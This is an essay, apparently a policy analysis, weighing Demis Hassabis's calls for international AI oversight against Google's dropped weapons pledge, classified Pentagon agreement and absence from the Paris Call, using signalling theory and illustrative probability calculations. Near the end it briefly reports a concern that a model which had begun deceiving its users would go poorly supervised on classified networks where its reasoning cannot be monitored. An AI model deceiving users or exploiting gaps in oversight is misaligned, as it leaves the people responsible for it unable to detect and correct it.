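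Some of the voluntary practices in the essay would reduce the danger. Better security makes a model harder to steal, and vetting makes an employee less likely to misuse one. Hassabis also wrote that the framework could become stricter as new risks emerged, so the body could later ask to see models before companies used them internally. But it would have to know the models existed, and a company that wasn't preparing a release would have no reason to report one. An IAEA for AI that monitored data centres, as he had wanted in 2025, would have had a better chance of detecting such models.

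### A slowdown without inspectors

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, was disappointed that Hassabis wanted to find out whether models were dangerous but had no plan for what to do if they were. Scher doubted that the body could order a slowdown, check whether companies complied or punish those that didn't.

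The mandatory stage would give the standards body some power. A company that can't sell its new model in the United States loses revenue, and investors may become less willing to pay for the next one. But this would slow release more than research. The company could keep training larger models while it waited for permission, and might end a "slowdown" further ahead of competitors that had really stopped. To prevent that, somebody would have to monitor training runs, and Hassabis did not give the standards body that job.

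Hassabis had earlier said he would support a pause only if everyone joined. A slowdown among the frontier laboratories is easier to arrange because there are few of them, and the leading American ones could agree to it without waiting for a treaty. It is also less stable because each laboratory would worry about any outside the agreement. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), some influential researchers had recently published a more demanding blueprint, "Plan A", which relies on international coordination to delay AI more capable than people.

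Federal supervision also matters because American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. Companies that agreed on their own to slow down could be sued, and they would be safer if a government agency had authorised the agreement. Morgan argues, however, that FINRA is unconstitutional, which would make it a poor model for any new regulator. Putting the AI body under an agency other than the SEC might also be difficult because, according to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

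### China and an American regulator

Hassabis wrote that the framework could cover frontier models from any country. A Chinese company would join by giving an unreleased model to an American organisation that works with US federal agencies and weapons laboratories. China's government would have obvious reasons to forbid this, and American officials would be very unlikely to let Google send Gemini to a similar institute in Beijing.

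Access to the US market is the plan's only incentive. It might persuade a company that sells a lot of software to Americans. It would do little to sway a developer that publishes its model's weights, because anyone can download them, and the US government would have to go after the users. Chinese developers were also good enough by then to manage without American approval. On 17 July, three days after the essay, the Chinese startup Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems, according to Claims Journal. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed such competition partly on Americans pushing for government approval of AI models.

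Nguyen and colleagues expect friendly governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant too about letting an American body funded by American companies settle international standards. They also warn that its findings could be military secrets. A test that shows how to carry out a new kind of cyberattack would help an attacker, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an attractive target for spies. The US government would want to classify some results, so other countries would have to take its word that a model was safe.

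Hassabis could reply that an international body has to begin somewhere, and that a good test developed in one country can be copied in others. A Chinese institute could run the same biological-weapons test on Chinese models without sending them abroad. That would improve safety even if the US and Chinese governments never inspected each other. But without inspections, neither government could confirm that the other had run the test honestly. The IAEA provides that kind of verification for nuclear material, and Hassabis's comparison with it had seemed to promise the same for AI.

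### From the White House to the companies

For a few weeks the American part of the plan looked likely to succeed. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The proposal would have given the technology and finance industries a larger role in setting safety standards. Hassabis was due in Washington the following week to argue for his version. He had told Axios that he hoped the new body would be operating "before year-end".

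When Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair on 5 August, Pichai told staff that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside work and could now give "his full attention" to shaping the future of AGI. In his own note, published with Pichai's, Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". He would keep advising the laboratory and running Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. By mid-August he was using the change to press for independent oversight of the most powerful models, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026).

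The wish to campaign may not be the only reason for the change. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, that several leading researchers had gone to competitors, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models. Pichai wrote in the August post that Google had to "accelerate all this work", three weeks after Hassabis had proposed a body that could slow the whole industry down. The two positions are compatible if Google intends to go as fast as it can until a regulator stops everyone, as companies in a race usually do. The change gave Hassabis more time to argue for a slowdown, but he gave up the post from which he could have started one at Google.

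The argument over speed became much more public in September. On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Hassabis, Altman and Musk all supported him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies had been discussing such a body before Amodei spoke.

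By then the federal half of the companies' plan was failing because a draft executive order for a body with government oversight had not won enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The three companies decided to go ahead without the order. People familiar with the matter told The Information, for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that the companies had tentatively named their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

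The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Incident reports would be a useful addition to Hassabis's plan, since they could cover accidents before a model's release. Stan adds that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

Without a federal supervisor, this is a much weaker arrangement than the one in the essay. FINRA can discipline a broker because the law requires brokers to belong to it and the SEC backs its decisions. Members could leave the companies' authority, and it would have no evident way to keep a model off the American market. A joint slowdown would carry more antitrust risk, and Gomez's charge that the largest laboratories were forming a cartel would be harder to answer. The companies could still achieve something by publishing their test results, because customers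 and legislators would then notice when a company released a model that had failed. Bill Gates and others said that month that self-regulation would not be enough.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Meanwhile, other governments were asking for the kind of cooperation Hassabis had wanted in 2025. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan reports. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards.

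On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Google does not appear to have given a public reason.

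It is hard to find a reason for Google's absence in the text, which asks for little more than the standards authority that Google was already planning with two of the signatories. Military contracts don't explain the absence either, because OpenAI and Microsoft also supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Google may have objected to a particular phrase, or may not have wanted to join a French initiative that the US government had stayed out of. A missing signature on such a weak document is poor evidence that Google opposes international oversight, but Google did pass up an easy chance to support it, even though it employs the best-known advocate of such oversight.

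UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more on 23 November, calling on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight. Hassabis had told Axios in July that within 18 months, openly available models might carry biological and nuclear dangers that no government could control. If countries finished the framework in November 2027, they would have about two months to put it into effect before Hassabis's 18 months ended.

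## How much the policy change should count against the calls for cooperation

Hassabis kept calling for oversight of frontier AI while Google dropped its weapons pledge, signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon and stayed out of the Paris Call. An official in Beijing or Brussels deciding whether to take him seriously cannot see what Google would do if an inspectorate existed, so the official has to infer it from what Hassabis says and what Google does. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. Their central result is that an observer learns something from a statement or an act only if an insincere party would have been less likely than a sincere one to produce it.

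### Cheap talk and costly signals

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the theory of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). One party knows something the other doesn't and sends a message, which the other reads before acting. Neither a true nor a false message carries a direct penalty for the sender. How much the reader learns depends on how far the two parties' interests differ.

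Suppose that a company's willingness to accept oversight lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that only the company knows the value. A government wants to give the company exactly that much trust, but the company always wants *b* more. If the company were asked for the exact value, it would exaggerate, and the government would stop believing it. The government can believe only vague messages, such as "low" and "high", and it responds to each with trust equal to the average value among companies that would send it. A company on the dividing line between the messages must be equally happy with either response, which puts the line at ½ − 2*b*. When *b* is 0.1, the government can learn from "high" that the value is above 0.3. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero and every company sends "high", so the government learns nothing from the message.

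Cheap talk can therefore inform people whose interests overlap. Hassabis and the Chinese government would both lose if AI escaped human control, so Chinese officials have some reason to believe his warnings about that danger. They have much less reason to believe an American company's claims that it can be trusted. In laboratory games, people who exchange free-form messages cooperate more than the standard theory predicts, but a defence ministry is more suspicious than the volunteers in those games.

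Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when an act is credible evidence about the person who does it. In its example, employers cannot tell which applicants are able. An able worker produces goods worth 2 and a less able one goods worth 1, while a unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else, an able worker who gets the education keeps 1.25 after paying for it, while a less able worker would keep only 0.5. Either could earn 1 without it, so only the able worker studies. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the education teaches nothing.

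Spence's result depends on education costing one worker more than the other. If it cost both the same, both would get it and employers would learn nothing from it. A ban on weapons work meets this condition in principle, because a company that plans to sell weapons loses more from the ban than a company that never wanted to sell them.

James Fearon applied the idea to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can tie his hands by making a public threat or promise, so that voters punish him if he backs down. He can also sink costs by spending money he cannot recover, for instance to mobilise troops. A later paper, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more mechanisms and explains that war can result when rivals cannot send credible signals.

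### Four kinds of cost in AI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment before a domestic or foreign audience, such as a statement of AI policy or a vote in an international body.
- Sunk costs are part of the commitment from the start, as when a government or company builds facilities for testing AI.
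- Instalment costs fall due in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems or tools that account for the chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is one example.

The table applies these categories to the main acts in Google's case.

| Act | Kind of signal | What an observer can infer |
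|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's calls for a CERN and an IAEA for AI | Mostly cheap talk | Very little about Google |
| The 2018 exclusions | Tying hands, with instalment costs in lost business | Google would give up some contracts when its staff insisted |
| Removal of the exclusions, February 2025 | Google untied its hands and paid a price in reputation | Freedom to take the work was worth more to Google than the price |
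| Withdrawal from the drone contest, February 2026 | A real cost, but Google gave another reason for it | Google's reviewers may refuse some weapons-related work |
| Classified agreement, April 2026 | Tying hands, towards the Pentagon | Google would accept weak limits to get or keep the business |
| Planned standards authority | A possible sunk cost | Little until the companies pay for it and accept its findings |

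*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes asking how "fakeable" a signal is, meaning how easy it is to send without doing what it implies. A call for an inspectorate is very easy to fake. Insincerity would harm Hassabis only if governments set up the inspectorate and he then opposed it, and no government has come close to setting one up. His July 2026 essay was a little riskier for him, because it described tests that a Gemini model might fail.

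The 2018 exclusions cost Google more, but how much more is debatable. The Next Web puts the Maven contract's value at a few million dollars when Google gave it up. Palantir took over the project, and its Maven investment has since grown to $13 billion. An observer should count only what Google expected to lose at the time, which was small for a company of its size. Management also resisted employee pressure at first, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, so an observer in 2018 learned more about the employees' power than about the managers' values.

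By removing the exclusions, Google showed how weakly they had constrained it. Breaking the promise brought criticism from rights groups, a letter from three senators and angrier staff, and Google was willing to accept those consequences. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote that Google had revised its Principles in a way that "signals its weakening commitment" to human rights.

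The classified agreement also limits the signals Google can send in future. Continuing verification, which CSET lists among the instalment costs, requires somebody to see how people use a system. Google cannot see how the military uses Gemini on a classified network, so it could not give a foreign government evidence of that use.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could become a sunk cost, since test facilities are one of CSET's examples. *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), noted that the authority still had to win wide acceptance in the industry and settle how its work would fit with government regulation. Spence's test is harder to pass, because a company might pay for such a body to head off stricter rules, and an insincere company could therefore find it just as good an investment as a sincere one would.

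### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers helps show how much each act should count. It starts with 200 hypothetical companies in Google's position, of which 100 would accept binding limits on their AI even if this seriously disadvantaged them and 100 would not. An observer who knows nothing else would give Google a 50% chance of being willing to accept such limits.

Most companies of both kinds call for international cooperation, since doing so makes them look responsible. If 90 of the willing companies and 80 of the unwilling ones make the call, then 90 of the 170 callers are willing, or 53%, so the observer learns almost nothing from the call.

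Some of these 170 companies then drop a pledge against weapons work. If 30% of the willing ones and 70% of the unwilling ones do so, the group that drops it has 27 willing companies and 56 unwilling ones. Google is in that group, so the chance that it is willing falls to 27 in 83, or about 33%.

If outside pressure is so strong that 60% of the willing companies also drop the pledge, the numbers become 54 and 56, and the chance is about 49%. On these figures, the calls and the removal almost cancel out, so the observer's estimate ends up close to where it started.

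| What the observer sees after the calls for cooperation | Likely if willing | Likely if unwilling | Chance that the company is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drops the pledge | 30% | 70% | 33% |
| It drops the pledge, and pressure affects willing companies | 60% | 70% | 49% |
| It drops the pledge, and pressure affects both kinds | 60% | 90% | 43% |
| It keeps the pledge | 70% | 30% | 72% |

The 49% depends on the generous assumption that pressure makes sincere companies give way but barely affects insincere ones. If the same pressure made insincere companies 90% likely to give way, the result would be 43%. The last row shows that Google could have raised an observer's estimate to 72% by keeping the pledge when it was expensive. Interviews are unlikely to raise the estimate that far, however many there are.

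Somebody who has called for an IAEA for AI once will probably do it again, sincere or not, so the tenth speech adds almost nothing to the first. Ten speeches therefore don't take the observer from 50% to 76%, as they would if each were separate evidence as strong as the first.

The choice between 33% and 49% depends on what counts as outside pressure. In February 2025, Google's rivals were selling to the military and a new administration had taken office, but nobody had publicly threatened Google, so the pressure was mainly business it stood to lose. The observer wants to know whether Google would accept limits "at real cost", and lost business is such a cost. Excusing the removal because the pledge had become expensive would therefore ignore most of the question. The lower figure is the better guide to whether Google would limit itself alone. The removal counts for less in judging whether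 Google would accept limits that also bound its rivals.

In 2026 the pressure was much harsher, because the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its refusal, but this does not fully explain Google's decisions. On 26 February, the day before Hegseth's order against Anthropic, Turner posted an internal message citing reports that Google was close to a classified deal for "all lawful use". According to the same reports, Google had already accepted such terms for unclassified work. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic was public by then, but Google had apparently made much of its move toward these terms before anyone knew how the Pentagon would punish a refusal.

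Turner's account also gives a reason to expect sincere people to give way. He was in Paris that week at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where organisers announced a poll of members on a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business, and a show of hands was almost unanimous. By his account, the association never held the poll or made the statement, although it had no military contracts to lose. Only Turner's side of this is public. If he is right, even people who have campaigned against autonomous weapons for years often fail to act when a powerful government is involved, so giving way is weaker evidence that someone was never sincere.

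Google's signing of the classified agreement adds little evidence beyond its removal of the pledge, because a company that has dropped its pledge will probably sign whatever its private views. If 80% of the willing companies and 90% of the unwilling ones would sign after dropping the pledge, the 33% estimate falls only to 30%. The agreement's terms are more informative, since OpenAI says it made its own sale with firmer limits.

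### Cooperation if others join

A company that stops while its rivals continue loses business without making the world much safer, so a leader who sincerely wants shared limits might keep competing while campaigning for them. Such a leader should favour rules that bind everyone and accept limits once rivals do.

Much of the record fits the view that Google would accept limits if its competitors did too. Hassabis said he would support a pause if every company and country joined, proposed tests for all frontier laboratories, and backed Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026. Google dropped its exclusions only after OpenAI and Anthropic had begun working with defence contractors.

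Hassabis's record on military work is much harder to square with a willingness to hold back if others do. A person who would give up weapons contracts if others did should propose a common limit on them. None of Hassabis's proposals from 2023 to 2026 contains one, although he signed the 2018 call for laws against lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to sign and accepted the consequences. Google could have joined it, but signed two months later. In Google's defence, OpenAI and xAI had signed by then, so a company willing to refuse only if all its rivals did would no longer have had a reason to hold out.

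Google also passed up some easy chances to show that it would cooperate if others did. It stayed out of the Paris Call, and in 2025 it opposed regulatory checkpoints that would have applied to its competitors too.

### Rhetoric that protects a reputation

A cynic would expect Hassabis to talk about cooperation most when Google needs good publicity, to stay vague about anything that would bind the company, and never to sacrifice anything for cooperation. His three-part scheme of early 2025 fits the second expectation well, since he named three institutions without saying what Google would contribute to any of them. His claim that Google's principles had not changed is also easier to explain as a defence of the company's image than as a description of the principles' text.

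The timing fits less well with the view that the calls for cooperation are only for appearances. DeepMind's founders fought for an ethics board and a military ban in 2014, when few people outside the field had heard of them, and Hassabis asked for an IAEA-style body in October 2023, more than a year before Google removed its pledge. The July 2026 essay also fits that view poorly, because the mandatory test and the possible slowdown could both cost Google money.

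Google's withdrawal from the drone contest is even harder for a cynic to explain. A company that used ethics mainly for publicity would have advertised the ethics review that apparently led to the withdrawal, but Google blamed a lack of resources. It may have cared more about its reputation with the Pentagon, which would not have liked the publicity, than with the public. The withdrawal would then be better evidence about Google's values, since the company got no credit for it. But it did little to signal those values to outsiders, who learned of it only from leaked records.

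### A speaker without control of the company

Hassabis could also mean everything he says but be unable to make Google act on it. If so, his statements should differ from the company's, and other people should be making the decisions that disappoint his critics. Both were often true. In the spring of 2025, he called for inspectors while Google recommended that governments test only their own companies. Google Cloud's military sales were also outside his control.

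But this explanation excuses him only for decisions he opposed, and he defended the new Principles in public and justified Google's defence work to its staff. If he had lost the argument, he could have stayed silent. Loyalty to the company might explain some of his support, but hardly all of it.

For other governments, Google's likely behaviour matters more than Hassabis's character. If Hassabis has little control over Google's decisions, his calls for cooperation are poor evidence of what Google would accept, even if he is sincere. In that case, a foreign official should ask Pichai for the same commitment in writing.

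### No conflict to explain

The IAEA's founders included states with growing nuclear arsenals. By that precedent, a company can supply an army and support inspection of dangerous AI without contradicting itself. If other governments agree, they should keep dealing with military suppliers on safety.

Governments have worked with AI companies that also do military work. Six governments signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Microsoft, both of which supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. A photograph in the article by Nguyen and colleagues shows Hassabis and Altman at a working lunch with G7 leaders on 17 June 2026, seven weeks after Google signed its classified agreement. This is weak evidence of approval, because governments may need the companies with the best models whatever they think of them. But it shows that military work has not excluded Google from the discussion.

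The IAEA is a limited precedent because its founders were states, which could promise each other access to reactors and provide it, while Google cannot promise anyone access to the Pentagon's networks. Civil and military work are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power.

Turner also raises a safety objection. He expects any credible argument for the safety of Google's models to rely on people monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because that reasoning may reveal deception. Google's staff cannot read it on a classified network, and Turner doubts that the military will have people trained to do so. A model that had begun to deceive its users would be poorly supervised there and have access to powerful decision-makers. Turner hopes that the Pentagon will develop the necessary expertise, but the public record does not show whether it has. If it has not,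 the agreement works against the kind of oversight that Hassabis wants, whatever his motives.

The four explanations are compatible. The evidence as a whole fits a man who wants common rules against dangerous AI abilities and loss of control, sees no reason for those rules to cover work for elected governments, and cannot commit Google by himself. His record gives much less support to the idea that he would give up Google's military business in exchange for an international agreement.

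### "Democracies should lead" and a body that includes China

Hassabis could sincerely want both democracies to lead in AI and most nations, including China, to agree on the rules. The two aims are compatible if leading means building the best systems and the rules cover only dangers that everyone shares. He could also mean that democracies should write the first rules and China should join later, which is roughly how he described the standards body in July 2026.

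China could keep competing for the lead in AI under common rules for shared dangers. But if democracies write the rules first, China would be joining a system its competitors designed, perhaps after falling behind in the technology, and inspection could then keep it behind. Hassabis has not said what China would get in return.

An American official could also hear the phrase as support, while a Chinese official could hear it as a plan to keep China second. CSET warned that the US government's own talk of "democratic AI" could cause a breach with partners who do not share its principles and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. A company that wanted China to take part would have had good reason to choose another slogan, so the wording is mild evidence that Google's February post was meant mainly for Washington.

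A reader can accept that democracies must stay ahead and still reject Google's contract. Turner calls this a false choice. He grants for the sake of argument that authoritarian states would win if the United States did without autonomous weapons, but points out that a company could still decide which uses to offer. It could also use its influence in Congress to ask for legal safeguards. The need for democracies to lead is a reason to sell AI to the Pentagon, but it does not explain why the limits on surveillance had to be unenforceable.

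### The Pentagon's doubts about Google

Some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026, which is the clearest evidence that anyone took the company's earlier restraint seriously. The New York Times report, *Google Sits Pretty as A.I. Rivals Compete for Pentagon Favor*, is based on two people familiar with the discussions and a former official. The former official said that some in the administration feared Google would "bow out again" even if it agreed to broad use of its AI.

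These officials had no reason to flatter Google, and they faced a practical risk if they misjudged it. Google had by then deleted the exclusions and become a Pentagon supplier, but some officials still gave weight to its decision eight years earlier to withdraw from Project Maven. According to the report, they remembered that withdrawal and not the wording of Google's Principles. Signalling theory would predict this, since the Principles were only a written statement and the withdrawal had disrupted the Pentagon's work.

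Google once walked away from military work under pressure, and the possibility that it might do so again worried the Pentagon but could have reassured a foreign government. The doubts came from a handful of anonymous people, though, and they either faded or did not matter enough to stop the Pentagon from signing with Google 40 days after the article appeared. The episode may even have weakened Google's terms. A supplier that has to convince a customer it will not leave again has a motive to accept the customer's wording, although no reporting shows that Google reasoned this way.

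### Reactions in China and elsewhere

Chinese officials have objected to the American military's use of commercial AI, but there is little sign that they have singled out Google. On 3 March 2026, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools for finding weaknesses in China's power grids. Without naming any company, Mao replied that the US government "even asks major tech companies" to serve its geopolitical and military targets (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

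Eight days later Jiang Bin, a defence-ministry spokesperson, responded to the Pentagon's demand that companies allow unrestricted use of their AI. Jiang said that unrestricted military use risked "technological runaway" and that humans must keep control of weapons, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang also promised that China would work with other nations on AI governance centred on the United Nations. These remarks did not mention Google either. Both spokespeople spoke before Google signed its classified agreement, but more than a year after it removed the pledge.

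Both officials blamed Washington. Jiang objected to a government that demands unrestricted use, and Mao to one that gives companies military tasks. If Beijing sees it that way, Google's policy change was a symptom of the problem, and keeping the pledge would not have reassured China much. But official statements serve their own purposes. China's armed forces are also developing AI, and it is as easy to call for "human primacy" as for "international cooperation".

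The Chinese press mostly relayed foreign reports of the story. The technology site 快科技 published the most hostile article, *原则都是骗人的！DeepMind科学家辞职曝光内幕* (2026), about Turner's resignation. Its headline declares that the principles were all lies and that Google wants to build AI weapons. This goes further than Turner, who accused Google of supplying AI without binding limits, not of building weapons itself.

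Other Chinese reports made the agreement sound stricter than it is. 新浪网's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), a post on the Sina portal relaying the Japanese agency Kyodo, reported that the deal excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, 王 (2026) retold the BBC's October report on the resignations from DeepMind for the news site Guancha. The Chinese text uses *bude*, "must not", for the contract's limits, where the leaked English has "should not". American lawyers consider that difference decisive, but few foreign readers are likely to judge Google by the contract's exact wording.

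The same article shows that Sofia Liguori, the engineer who left in October, did change her mind about the company. She told the BBC that Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries had made her lose confidence that the company was true to the values it professed. She had worked there for three years, so her judgement deserves more weight than a headline writer's, although staff who stayed may have concluded the opposite.

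Chinese commentary on the standards body raised different objections. *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), published on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports criticism by Nguyen and colleagues, including their doubts about the regulator's independence and international credibility, and discusses what China can learn from it. It also repeats a proposal to include allied governments from the start, which would not help China. These objections would apply to an American body funded by American companies even if Google had never sold anything to a military.

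The available record contains no Chinese official's assessment of Hassabis's proposals and no substantial Chinese academic study of Google's decisions. Most other governments' views on Google's military work are also unclear. The claim that removing the pledge has damaged the prospects of an international agreement is therefore a prediction about how governments ought to react, supported by very few observed reactions.

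### What a company's policy shows about its government

A foreign government deciding whether to negotiate cares mostly about what the United States would do, and Google's policy is poor evidence of that. CSET notes that companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their incentives may differ from those of their home country. When Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir took over the work, and the American military kept using AI for drone footage. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, eight other companies signed.

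The earlier arithmetic shows how little the policy change can shift an estimate. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a Chinese official gives a 10% chance that the United States would admit international inspectors to its AI laboratories. Suppose also that Google was 60% likely to drop its pledge if the United States would admit them, and 65% likely if it would not. The two figures are close because Google's reasons were mainly its own. On learning that Google has dropped the pledge, the official should lower the estimate from 10% to about 9%.

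The US government provided better evidence. It refused to sign the non-binding statement at the Paris summit a week after Google changed its Principles. In April 2026 Axios reported that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI. Turner notes that the Pentagon's budget request that year asked for more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. A budget is stronger evidence than any company's web page because it commits money and comes from the party that would have to sign a treaty.

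The Pentagon has also said explicitly that suppliers do not make its policy. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) quote Emil Michael, who concluded from the dispute with Anthropic that "the rules and the policies of the United States military" cannot be in one company's hands. A company's promise to limit military use would therefore bind the government only as far as the contract did, and the government could look for another supplier.

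Companies still have some influence over what the military can do. Toh and Mullins report that months after blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems and might not have found an adequate replacement. If several of the best laboratories had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting them and using weaker models. A foreign government could have learned something from that, because it would have changed what the United States could do. Google was large enough to make the laboratories more likely to insist on those limits together, so its decision in April 2026 matters more to other governments than the paragraph it deleted in February 2025.
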